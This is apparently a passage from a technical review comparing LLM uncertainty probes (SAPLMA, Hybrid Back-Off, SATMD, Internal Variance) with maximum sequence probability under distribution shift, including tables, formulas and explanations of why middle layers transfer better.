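The two plain linear probes differ only in how their weights are found. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps, while the closed-form method solves directly for the weights with the least squared error on the training data. A hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers and there are only 1,800 examples, so the direct solution can usually reproduce every training label exactly, including the noise, which probably explains why it transfers poorly. Compressing the hidden state into fewer numbers first, with principal component analysis (PCA), recovers much of the lost performance.

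Srey and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion with Qwen-3-8B. Their multi-layer and convolutional probes improved some weak features in-distribution but generally transferred worse than linear probes trained by gradient descent. The two studies' results differ slightly on whether a bigger probe does harm, but neither shows a benefit under shift. Srey and colleagues' results don't provide an independent check on layer choice, because their hidden-state features come from the final layer or from all layers together, not from the middle layer alone.

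### Probes against sequence probability on short answers

A middle-layer probe that beats a final-layer probe may still not be worth training, because on short answers it also has to compete with MSP. The table shows the PRR of several scores for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA. Uhead is a small transformer that takes attention weights and token probabilities as input. SATMD measures how far an answer's hidden states lie from those of training examples, and HUQ-SATMD combines SATMD with MSP.

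| Score | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Different-task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| SAPLMA, middle | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| SAPLMA, final | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Uhead, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| SATMD | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

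The better probes beat MSP by 0.06 PRR on familiar data, but every probe scores below MSP on unfamiliar data. Only HUQ-SATMD, which includes MSP, exceeds it there, slightly and only under leave-one-out training. The middle-layer probe is the best pure probe in all four shifted settings, but its PRR is at least 0.22 below that of MSP when the training mixture has no similar questions.

The case for a probe is weaker still for Gemma-2-9B. Even in-distribution, the middle-layer SAPLMA probe scores 0.58, compared with 0.64 for MSP. The probe's score falls to 0.35 under leave-one-out training.

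The results behind the averages vary by dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, the leave-one-out probe scores 0.57 on SciQ against 0.58 for MSP, but 0.48 on TriviaQA against 0.69. The probe still trails MSP when exact match is the label, scoring 0.48 against 0.69 on Llama's short answers. Stacey and colleagues also tried several other untrained scores, including methods that sample a number of answers and compare them. None was clearly better than MSP on short answers, and sampling takes far more compute.

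For short answers, a builder who expects unfamiliar questions and has no labels for them should use MSP rather than a probe on any layer. A probe is useful when the labelled examples resemble the questions it will be used on, and even then it is only slightly better than MSP.

### Hybrid Back-Off

Stacey and colleagues responded by combining the two in a method called Hybrid Back-Off (HBO), which uses the middle-layer probe for answers that resemble the training data and shifts towards MSP as answers become less familiar. Earlier hybrids also mixed a supervised score with MSP. One of them, HUQ-SATRMD, instead uses MSP alone for familiar examples and adds the supervised score for unfamiliar ones, where probes are least reliable.

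HBO needs a measure of familiarity, and uses the Mahalanobis distance. If μ is the mean of the training examples' feature vectors and Σ their covariance matrix, the distance of a new vector h is

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

Unlike ordinary distance, it takes account of how much the training data vary in each direction, so a deviation counts for more where the training examples are all alike. HBO places the new answer's distance among those of the N training examples. If it has rank r, counting from the nearest, then R = r / (N + 1) runs from near 0 for very familiar answers to 1 for answers further out than any training example. The weights are

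w(MSP) = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and 1 otherwise; w(probe) = 1 − w(MSP).

Because the two scores are on different scales, HBO first replaces each with its rank among the test answers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose an answer has R = 0.2, an uncertainty rank of 0.9 from the probe, and a rank of 0.4 from MSP. The probe gets a weight of 0.3 and MSP gets 0.7, so the combined uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. With R = 0.6, the probe would get a weight of zero, and the combined uncertainty would be the MSP rank, 0.4.

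The probe never gets more than half the weight. Even if the test answers were spread over the distances exactly like the training examples, half of them would be scored by MSP alone and the probe's average weight would be one eighth. This small contribution is enough to help on familiar data:

| Model and score, short answers | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Three stronger shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
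| Llama-3.1-8B, MSP | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HBO | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MSP | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HBO | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

In almost every shifted setting, HBO does better than the earlier hybrids, often by a wide margin. Its advantage over MSP is smaller. Under the three stronger shifts, HBO and MSP have the same PRR to two decimals, as expected if nearly all the answers lie far from the training data. Under leave-one-out training, HBO's PRR is 0.04 higher than MSP's on Llama and 0.03 lower on Gemma. HBO mainly protects against the probe's collapse on out-of-distribution data while keeping some of the probe's in-distribution benefit.

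Stacey and colleagues chose between two versions of the rule by their results on SciQ, which is also one of the test datasets. This overlap hardly affects the outcome, since without SciQ the Llama scores are 0.66 in-distribution and 0.59 under leave-one-out training. Computing the ranks requires a whole batch of answers, so an operator who scores answers one at a time would need stored earlier scores to rank each new one against.

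HBO fails on long answers because MSP is no longer a safe fallback. In distribution, HBO's PRR is 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma, compared with 0.32 on both models for the middle-layer probe alone. Under distribution shift, HBO stays close to chance.

### Why earlier robustness claims conflict

Many papers had reported that their probes transfer well. To see how these claims fit with the ProbeDrift results, Stacey and colleagues reviewed 16 papers on probes and related methods published since 2024. Three contain no out-of-distribution test. No two of the other 13 use the same combination of test datasets, so their results can't be compared directly. Six of the 13 test only one kind of shift, and some rely entirely on synthetic data.

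The baselines vary as much as the tests. Many papers lack a strong untrained baseline, as noted earlier, and eight of the 13 lack a simple probe trained on an intermediate layer. Seven papers report a method that beats all its baselines on average under shift, but none of them includes both kinds of baseline. The only paper with both is Kossen and colleagues' study of semantic entropy probes. A new method can easily appear robust if it is compared with a final-layer probe or other trained methods that fail under shift in the same way.

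The type of shift can greatly affect a method's performance, as HUQ-SATMD's results show. The paper that introduced it used leave-one-out tests, and ProbeDrift confirms that it does well in that setting, with a PRR of 0.59 on Llama's short answers, slightly above MSP. When trained on a single question-answering dataset instead, it scores −0.14. Uhead's low scores call for more caution because it was designed to check individual claims within a text, whereas ProbeDrift uses it to score whole answers. Its results there therefore do not directly contradict the original ones.

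## Why middle layers might transfer better: analyses of the model's layers

In five of the six models that Stacey and colleagues tested, probes on the middle layer held up better on unfamiliar data than probes on the final layer. The reason isn't clear from the scores. Late layers may specialise in choosing the next token, so that their hidden states depend heavily on wording and format. Models may also represent uncertainty differently for different tasks, but less so in the middle layers. Another possibility is that the mistakes themselves arise in the middle of the network. The gap could also have a simpler cause, such as larger activations in late layers or overfitting. Most of the evidence for these explanations is indirect, because it comes from studies that didn't compare how well different layers transfer.

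### Late layers and the next token

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, investigated what each layer does by removing one layer at a time or swapping two neighbours. They ran GPT-2 and Pythia models on a million tokens of text. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Removing the first layer was ruinous, while the middle layers tolerated both changes well. From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that a language model works in four stages, with fuzzy boundaries between them:

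| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention concentrates on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of meaning | Probes for such features improve, but the next-token prediction hardly takes shape |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn the features into candidate next tokens | Neurons appear that raise the probabilities of particular tokens |
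| Residual sharpening | Remove features that add noise to the prediction | Neurons that lower token probabilities outnumber those that raise them |

To see when the prediction takes shape, they used the logit lens, which puts an intermediate hidden state straight through the output head as if it came from the final layer. They then compared the resulting probabilities Q with the model's final probabilities P, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

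KL = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x)).

If the final layer gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and all other tokens together 0.1, an intermediate layer that gives them 0.5 and 0.5 has a divergence of 0.37 from the final layer. An intermediate layer that gives "Paris" 0.8 and the others 0.2 has a divergence of 0.04. Lad and colleagues found very little progress towards the final prediction during feature engineering. The conversion into next-token predictions begins only about halfway through the network.

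This would make the middle layer a good place for an uncertainty probe, because it comes after most of the features of meaning have formed and before the model converts them into particular words. A final-layer probe trained on news summaries would learn from hidden states that mostly concern the next word, so its weights could easily depend on the style of those summaries. Lad and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which altering a model's representation of truth had the most effect in the feature-engineering layers.

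However, these studies did not include uncertainty probes, and their models are older than the ones in ProbeDrift. Qwen-2.5-3B would be a good test of the next-token explanation, because its probes transfer best from layer 26 of 36. If the explanation is right, the logit lens should show predictions taking shape later in Qwen-2.5-3B than in Llama-3.1-8B.

Intermediate layers also have an advantage outside uncertainty estimation. *Layer by Layer* (Skean and colleagues, 2025) found that they can beat the final layer on a variety of language tasks. It also tested image models, and *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) summarises those results. Intermediate layers helped in autoregressive image models, which learn to predict an image piece by piece, but the final layer remained best in image models with other training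 objectives. This is what we would expect if learning to predict the next piece makes the final layer less useful for anything else.

But Odonnat and colleagues also cite two studies that found intermediate layers to be best in image models that are not autoregressive, in one case particularly under distribution shift. In their own experiment, they trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested them on copies with added noise, blur, snow or altered contrast. The best layer was earlier when the corruption was worse. Late layers may therefore specialise in whatever the model was trained to do, such as next-token prediction.

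Odonnat and colleagues found that the best fixed place to probe language models is at 60% of the depth. Probing there recovers on average 86% of the improvement that the best location offers over the final hidden state. That depth is within the range that worked well in ProbeDrift, although Odonnat and colleagues' probes do ordinary classification rather than predict correctness.

### Different directions for different tasks

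A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe's score depends on how far a hidden state lies along it. Cohen and colleagues compared the directions of probes trained on different datasets, using cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. At layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, it was close to 0 for nearly all pairs of probes, except those that included a probe trained on all the datasets together. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the model has several types of uncertainty. Related tasks seem to share some of these types, since in Qwen2.5-7B the probes for three sets of maths problems each worked well on the other two sets.

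Two probes can give the same scores even when the cosine between their weights is near 0, so a low cosine is limited evidence that they measure different things. For example, if two features always have the same value, probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 but give every answer the same score. Something similar can happen on a larger scale in hidden states, which contain many correlated numbers. Training two probes on separate halves of one dataset would show how low the cosine falls when the task is the same.

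The poor accuracy of these probes on other datasets is better evidence, but it is also flawed because accuracy depends on the probe's cut-off as well as its ranking of answers. A probe trained on a dataset where most answers are right may label nearly every answer right on a harder dataset, even if it still ranks them well. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it would distinguish a bad cut-off from a bad direction.

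If the directions do differ, that explains why probes fail on new tasks, but it explains why final-layer probes fail more only if the directions are more alike in the middle layers. Cohen and colleagues tested transfer at only one layer per model, so their results can't show whether this is true. They report better transfer in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B than in the base model, but their results come from layer 15 for the tuned version and layer 26 for the base model. Some of the improvement they attribute to tuning might come from using an earlier layer.

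Cohen and colleagues also found that precision drops in late layers on familiar data. A drop from 0.75 to 0.60, for example, would mean 40 false alarms per 100 flagged answers instead of 25. They interpret the drop as late-layer probes flagging more of the incorrect answers, but this doesn't fit their own definition of precision, because catching more errors would not by itself lower it. The drop suggests that final-layer probes are less selective even when the data doesn't change, but it isn't evidence that the directions for different tasks grow further apart.

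### What changes when the data change

Stacey and colleagues examined the same problem with partial least squares (PLS), a method that compresses many features into a few that are useful for predicting a target. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states at layer 16, with the rank of each answer's AlignScore as the target. With two components, it works like this:

1. Subtract the training average from every feature and from the target.
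2. Give each feature a weight proportional to its covariance with the target, and scale the weights so that they form a vector of length 1.
3. Multiply each answer's features by these weights and add them up. The total is the answer's first coordinate.
4. Remove from the features everything the first coordinate can predict, then repeat steps 2 and 3 on what is left to get a second coordinate.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the target from the two coordinates.

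With only two features, whose covariances were 0.3 and 0.4, the first weights would be 0.6 and 0.8. An answer with centred features of 1.0 and 0.5 would then have a first coordinate of 1.0. Stacey and colleagues kept their weights fixed to compute the coordinates of the test answers, which they plotted as points on a plane, coloured by AlignScore.

When the training and test data come from the same dataset, better and worse answers form partly separate clusters. The clusters overlap more under leave-one-out training and largely merge when the training data come from a different task. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual AlignScores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

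| Test dataset | In-distribution, training data | In-distribution, test data | Leave-one-out, training data | Leave-one-out, test data | Different-task, training data | Different-task, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| PubmedQA | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.62 | −0.07 | 0.55 | −0.09 |

Training probes on a different task instead of in-distribution data lowers their test correlation from 0.52 to 0.25 on SciQ. On PubmedQA, which has longer answers, the correlation falls from 0.35 to −0.09, too low to be useful. Yet linear probes work when Stacey and colleagues train and test them on each dataset separately. The hidden states therefore contain information about correctness, but the features that indicate a good summary differ from those that indicate a good answer to a biomedical question.

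In the leave-one-out result for PubmedQA, the projection fits the training mixture well (0.62), but the test correlation is slightly negative. This may be because the projection partly learns to tell the training datasets apart. GPT-5 judged 93% of SciQ answers to be correct but only 62.5% of TriviaQA answers. A direction that only separates these two datasets would correlate with correctness across the mixture, but it wouldn't help rank answers within a new dataset.

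A probe can also use answer format as a cue within a single dataset. The PubmedQA answers form two distinct groups, with bare yes or no answers that have low AlignScores in one and answers with an explanation in the other. A probe gets some of its in-distribution score by telling these groups apart, which requires no information about whether an explanation is right. Stacey and colleagues found that this alone isn't enough for good performance, and that better and worse answers are also somewhat separable within the larger group.

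All these projections use layer 16, so they help explain why even a middle-layer probe fails under shift, but not why a final-layer probe usually does worse. Repeating them at layer 32 would show whether the correlations fall further there.

### Where errors arise

In each layer, a feed-forward network follows the attention step and processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to the hidden state. Bu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *DUD*, used causal tracing to measure how each part affects the model's answer. They first run the model normally and store the outputs of every part. Then they add random noise to the input vectors, which usually lowers the probability of the answer. Finally, they repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring the stored output of one part in one layer. The restoration score for that part is

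S = (P_restored − P_noisy) / (P_clean − P_noisy),

averaged over the answer's tokens. If the probability is 0.8 in the clean run and 0.3 in the noisy run, a part that brings it back to 0.4 has a score of 0.2. Most scores turn out to be negative, because a clean output doesn't fit the noisy hidden state around it. A part that lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.1 has a score of −0.4. Bu and colleagues treat large negative scores as a sign of fragility, and find them more often when the answer is wrong.

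They locate this fragility particularly in the feed-forward networks of the middle layers. Their layer-by-layer results only partly support this. The table shows where the restoration scores best distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with ranges across four question-answering datasets.

| Model | Feed-forward, best layer | Feed-forward, AUROC | Attention, best layer | Attention, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
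| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 23–24 | 0.67–0.86 | 15–24 | 0.65–0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 15 | 0.66–0.70 | 22–26 | 0.69–0.74 |
| Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) | 20–38 | 0.60–0.70 | 28–39 | 0.60–0.71 |

The feed-forward scores peak near the middle in Qwen, and in Gemma on three of the four datasets. But in both models the attention scores are more informative and peak later. In Llama, the feed-forward scores are more informative and peak at about three quarters of the depth. Bu and colleagues conclude that the most informative layers are late ones and that there is no single "golden layer". When they removed the early, middle or late third of Llama's layers from their probe's input, average AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 respectively.

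Their probe, which uses the restoration scores of all layers, transfers well. When trained on TriviaQA and tested on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, it had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.64 for SAPLMA. This suggests that different tasks share some signs of error, but it isn't evidence that those signs are in the middle layers.

Knowing where an error arises is also not enough to tell which layer to probe. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so a mistake made at layer 16 can remain visible at layer 32 unless later layers cancel or obscure it. Errors that arise mid-network would explain why probes on early layers perform poorly, but the weakness of the final layer needs another explanation, such as specialisation in predicting the next token.

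### Activation scale and overfitting

Lad and colleagues found that the outputs of the feed-forward networks grow with depth and are largest in the last layers, so final hidden states may contain larger numbers. A uniform change in their size would do little harm to a linear probe. If every answer in a new dataset had activations twice as large, w·f would double for all of them, leaving their order, and so PRR, unchanged. A change in size could disrupt a probe if it varies between answers, or if the probe is non-linear, as SAPLMA is. Scale could also affect training, because gradient descent is sensitive to the size of its inputs.

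For language models, Odonnat and colleagues recommend the output of a normalisation step, which rescales each token's vector. This location differs from the final hidden state in both depth and normalisation, so comparing the two locations can't show whether the scale explanation is correct.

Overfitting clearly happens in these experiments. On SciQ, even the two-component projection has a correlation of 0.74 on its training data and 0.52 on new examples. On PubmedQA, the two in-distribution correlations are almost equal, at 0.38 and 0.35, but the projection still fails when the training data come from elsewhere, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole reason.

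The number of weights doesn't explain the gap between layers either, since the middle and final hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B are the same length. The final layer could still contain more accidental patterns for a probe to fit, in which case regularisation, which penalises large weights, should help. In ProbeDrift, regularisation raised the different-task PRR of a linear probe with closed-form weights from 0.05 to 0.11, while removing one or two of SAPLMA's own layers made almost no difference. But Stacey and colleagues tested these changes only on probes of the middle layer. They did train probes of both layers on four times as much data, and the gap remained.

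### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Next-token specialisation has the best support of these explanations, since it predicts a weak final layer and fits the results on other language tasks. The evidence is still indirect, because a new task in ProbeDrift changes much more than the wording. A more direct experiment would ask a model the same questions twice, once for a one-word answer and once for a full sentence. It would train a probe on one format and test it on the other, at every layer, using only questions that the model gets right in both formats or wrong in both. If wording is the problem, the probe's performance should drop much more at the final layer than at the middle one.

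The other explanations need different changes:

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks share more directions mid-network | Compare probe directions across datasets at every layer, with two halves of one dataset as a control | Directions are most alike in the middle layers |
| Errors arise mid-network | Trace errors and measure probe transfer in the same set of models | Models whose errors arise later also have later best layers |
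| Activation scale | Rescale every hidden state to the same length before training | The gap between middle and final layers shrinks |
| Overfitting | Strengthen regularisation step by step on both layers | The final layer catches up under shift |

The rescaling and regularisation experiments are the cheapest, since they can reuse stored hidden states and only the probes need retraining.

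## Experiments on the kind of internal signal

A probe can use a language model's hidden states, attention weights, token probabilities, or a summary that compresses all the layers into a few numbers. Stacey and colleagues compared several of these signals and found that hidden states from the middle layer transfer best. Srey and colleagues found that raw hidden states lose much of their lead on new answer formats, and they recommend compressed features instead. These findings only partly conflict, because Srey and colleagues did not test a middle layer on its own.

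### The main features and their formulas

Most features are averages over the answer's tokens. Some use attention heads, the parallel units that carry out a layer's attention step. Each head gives the current token and all earlier ones weights that sum to 1. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so a feature with one number per head has 1,024 numbers.

| Feature | What the probe receives | Numbers for Llama-3.1-8B |
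|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of layer l | Mean of h(l, t) over the answer's tokens t | 4,096 |
| Recent-token attention | Each head's mean weight on the previous token and on the one before it | 2,048 |
| Lookback ratio | Each head's mean of A_in / (A_in + A_out) | 1,024 |
| Top-m probabilities | Mean of the m highest next-token probabilities, in order, with m = 10 | 10 |
| SATMD | Each layer's mean distance D(h(l, t)) from correct answers | 33 |
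| Internal Variance | Circular variance, log-determinant and entropy | 3 |

The lookback ratio measures how much an attention head attends to the input relative to the answer so far. It is A_in / (A_in + A_out), where A_in is the head's mean weight on an input token and A_out is its mean weight on an earlier answer token. If a head puts a total weight of 0.60 on 20 question tokens and 0.35 on five earlier answer tokens, then A_in is 0.03, A_out is 0.07 and the ratio is 0.3. The feature comes from work on statements that a given document doesn't support, where a low ratio may mean that the model is drawing more on its own words than on the document.

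Top-m probabilities, those of the m most likely tokens at a step, show how the model's confidence is spread. When the top token has a probability of 0.50, the second may have 0.45, making the two nearly tied, or the rest may be spread thinly over many tokens. The highest probability alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

SATMD uses the same Mahalanobis distance as Hybrid Back-Off, with a separate mean and covariance matrix for each layer. In their version, Srey and colleagues compute both from the hidden states of correct training answers, so a large distance means that an answer's hidden states differ from those of correct answers.

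Internal Variance starts from the token-averaged hidden state of each layer, v_l. Its first component, circular variance, measures how much the layers' directions differ:

circular variance = 1 − ‖ mean over l of v_l / ‖v_l‖ ‖.

The result is 0 if all layers point in the same direction and 0.29 for two layers at right angles. The second component is log det(C) / (L + 1), where L is the number of layers and C is the covariance matrix between layers, computed across the 4,096 coordinates of the vectors (with a small constant added to its diagonal). Two layers with variance 1 and covariance 0.9 have a determinant of 0.19, which gives −0.83, whereas two uncorrelated layers give 0. Lower values mean the layers contain more similar numbers. The third component is the mean entropy of the next-token probabilities, −Σ p · log p, so Internal Variance also includes information from the output.

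### ProbeDrift's comparison with a fixed probe

Stacey and colleagues kept SAPLMA's architecture and changed only its input. The table gives the PRR averaged over Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the three ProbeDriftLight datasets.

| Probe input | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Different-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, middle layer | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Attention to the previous token | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
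| Hidden state, final layer | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 |

Attention probes do almost as well as middle-layer probes, except when the training data come from a different task, where the middle-layer probes lead by 0.12. Repeated runs of the middle-layer probe on Llama had a standard deviation of 0.05 when averaged over the three datasets. If the attention probes and Gemma vary about as much, the lead is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real. The gap of 0.01 under leave-one-out training is too small to distinguish from noise.

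As a probe's only input, token probabilities did worst and the lookback ratio second worst. The choice between hidden states and attention matters less than the choice of layer. Moving from the middle layer to the final one lowers the score by 0.30 on a different task, more than twice the drop from replacing the middle-layer hidden state with attention weights.

The full ProbeDrift comparison also includes SATMD and a variant, SATRMD, that normalises each distance using a separate reference set. On short answers, SATRMD has a higher in-distribution PRR than SATMD (0.47 versus 0.30 for Llama, and 0.53 versus 0.41 for Gemma). Under leave-one-out training, its PRR is higher for Gemma (0.33 versus 0.27) but lower for Llama (0.17 versus 0.35). The middle-layer SAPLMA probe beats plain SATMD in every short-answer comparison except one, in which the Gemma probes were trained on one dataset from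 a different task and SATMD scored 0.22 to SAPLMA's 0.21.

SATMD may be weak because the covariance matrix is hard to estimate. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the matrix has more than eight million distinct entries, but a thousand short answers contain only a few thousand tokens. Even with more data, SATMD may be weak on questions from a new dataset, because all the answers may lie far from the training data and the differences between their distances may have little to do with correctness.

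### Nineteen features on short answers

Srey and colleagues compared 19 features on five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-4B, Qwen-3-8B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used seven datasets with three answer formats. TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA ask for short answers, BoolQ and StrategyQA for yes or no, and CommonsenseQA and ARC are multiple choice. They used an LLM judge to label the short answers and compared the rest directly with the reference answers. In separate experiments they varied the prompts and the labels, and they also tested the probes on open-ended text.

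The next table gives AUROC for linear probes. The in-distribution column averages over all five models, while the two transfer columns are for Qwen-3-8B only, so small differences between in-distribution and transfer scores may come from the difference in models.

| Probe input | In-distribution | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, mean of all layers and tokens | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
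| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Hidden state, last token of final layer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Recent-token attention | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Hidden states, all layers joined | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Top-m probabilities from every layer | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Internal Variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Top-m probabilities | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| SATMD | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Log-determinant alone | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

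On familiar data, raw hidden states and attention score highest, with little difference between them. Joining all the layers scores slightly lower than using a single vector, even though it gives the probe far more information. The lookback ratio does as well as the hidden states with about a quarter as many input values. The compressed features are clearly worse at ranking, but Internal Variance has the best calibration, with an expected calibration error of 0.15, compared with 0.21 to 0.27 for hidden states and attention and 0.62 for SATMD.

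On Qwen-3-8B, 128 to 256 labelled answers are nearly enough to train a probe, even on the final-layer hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers. This applies only to data like that used in training, since ProbeDrift's probes were unreliable on a different task even with 7,200 training examples.

### Which features survive a change of format

The raw features still outperform Internal Variance when only the dataset changes, for instance from TriviaQA to SciQ. The lookback ratio stays at 0.82, compared with 0.76 for Internal Variance. When the answer format changes, Internal Variance barely changes, but the lookback ratio falls almost to chance and below Internal Variance. There is therefore reason to give up the raw features if a probe trained on trivia will be used on multiple choice, but not if it will be used on new trivia questions.

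The lookback ratio may depend so much on format because it partly encodes the length of the answer. At the first answer token there are no earlier answer tokens, so A_out is 0 and the ratio is always 1. A two-token answer therefore averages at least 0.5 in every head, while a longer one can average much less. Length may help to predict errors on trivia questions, but it can hardly help on multiple-choice questions if every answer is a single letter in a fixed phrase.

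The ratio also depends on the input's length. In the earlier example, spreading the same total weight of 0.60 over 200 input tokens instead of 20 lowers the ratio from 0.30 to 0.04. A shift that affected all answers equally would not change their ranking, but BoolQ's passages differ in length, so the ratio also varies for reasons unrelated to correctness.

Compression alone does not make a feature robust. SATMD reduces an answer to one number per layer and still falls below chance on a new format. The good result for Internal Variance also calls for caution, because its three components have AUROCs of only 0.52, 0.53 and 0.58 when used alone in-distribution, but reach 0.76 together. This may be because all three vary with something irrelevant, such as answer length, and the probe can cancel this variation by subtracting one component from another.

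The log-determinant is odder still, because it scores higher on new datasets than on familiar ones. Srey and colleagues attribute this to the linear probe, which can learn only a direction and a threshold from a single number. If higher values mean "correct" in one dataset and "incorrect" in another, the probe ranks answers in reverse, and an AUROC of 0.72 becomes 0.28. They found such near-reversals between probes trained on different datasets and tested on the same one, and warn against taking the apparent gain as real. Their explanation may be incomplete, since several hundred labels should be enough to find the right direction for a number that ranks answers that well. Two of Internal Variance's three components are unstable when used alone, and its score of 0.75 comes from one model. On Gemma-3-12B, Srey and colleagues saw the same broad pattern but a substantially different order of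 features.

### Hidden states in the two studies

The two studies' hidden-state results are compatible, because the studies use similar names for different inputs. ProbeDrift's middle and final hidden states each come from one layer and are averaged over the answer's tokens. The "last" embedding of Srey and colleagues is h(L, T), the final layer at the last token. It combines the layer that did badly in ProbeDrift with a single token, so ProbeDrift's results would lead us to expect its poor transfer to new formats.

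Their "mean" embedding averages over every layer as well as every token, which is not the same as using the middle layer. If late hidden states contain larger numbers, as the measurements of Lad and colleagues suggest, they dominate the average. The "mean" embedding beats the "last" embedding by 0.04 on new formats, but the two differ in both layers and tokens, so this comparison can't show which difference helped.

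The joined version includes the middle layer, but for Qwen-3-8B it has more than 150,000 numbers, and the probe must learn which ones to use from about 800 training answers. The joined version's weak transfer is therefore little evidence of how well a probe given only the middle layer would transfer.

ProbeDrift, in turn, does not include Internal Variance, and this gap is just as important. The two studies therefore do not show whether a middle-layer hidden state would beat Internal Variance on a new format. Adding the token-averaged state of layer 18 to the experiments on Qwen-3-8B, which has 36 layers, would settle this for one model with little extra work.

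Studies disagree about the lookback ratio. Srey and colleagues found it among the best features on familiar data, but in ProbeDrift the original lookback method has an in-distribution PRR of only 0.27 on Llama's short answers and 0.34 on Gemma's. This may be partly because Stacey and colleagues fitted it with closed-form linear regression, which also did badly on hidden states. But the ratio was weak with the SAPLMA architecture too, so the fitting method can't be the whole explanation. The datasets may also explain part of the difference, since four of the seven used by Srey and colleagues have yes/no or multiple-choice answers.

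### Why token probabilities look both poor and robust

Srey and colleagues list top-m probabilities among the features that retain more of their performance, while in ProbeDrift token probabilities are the worst input. The disagreement is partly about whether "robust" means a small drop in performance or a high score after the drop. On a new format, the AUROC of top-m probabilities falls by 0.16, compared with 0.19 for the mean hidden state and 0.27 for the lookback ratio. But the mean hidden state starts higher and still scores 0.64 on the new format, against 0.59 for top-m probabilities, which makes it the more useful of the two for someone who has to pick one probe.

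The two studies also change the data in different ways. Srey and colleagues move between formats that all have short answers, where a high probability usually indicates a correct answer. In ProbeDrift's different-task setting, a probe is trained only on summaries and then has to rank trivia answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, MSP has a PRR of 0.69 on TriviaQA, but 0.10 on the summaries of CNN/DailyMail and −0.13 on those of XSum. A probe trained on these summaries may therefore learn to ignore high probabilities, or even to treat them as a sign of a worse answer, which is the wrong rule for short answers.

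Untrained MSP avoids this problem because it always treats more probable answers as more reliable. Training can therefore make a good signal worse. In SATRMD-MSP, the probe receives MSP as an input along with the SATRMD distances. On Llama's short answers, SATRMD-MSP has a PRR of 0.60 in-distribution, slightly above the 0.57 of MSP alone. Its PRR drops to 0.30 under leave-one-out training and to 0.20 on a different task, while that of MSP stays at 0.57.

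Averaging over tokens causes a further loss. MSP decreases as an answer gets longer, whereas perplexity, a related score, uses the average logarithm of the token probabilities and so removes the effect of length. An answer of one token at 0.8 and an answer of three tokens at 0.8 each have the same perplexity, but their MSPs are 0.80 and 0.51. The difference can be large in practice:

| Test dataset | Llama-3.1-8B, MSP | Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | Gemma-2-9B, MSP | Gemma-2-9B, perplexity |
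|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| CoQA | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

On SciQ, most of the PRR disappears when the length effect is removed. Both studies average the probabilities over tokens before passing them to the probe, so the probe's input is closer to perplexity than to MSP. A weak probe on token probabilities is therefore not evidence against MSP. The comparison by Srey and colleagues also lacks a strong baseline, because their "MSP" is an average too, and its AUROC is below 0.60 even on familiar data.

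### Two methods that read patterns across layers

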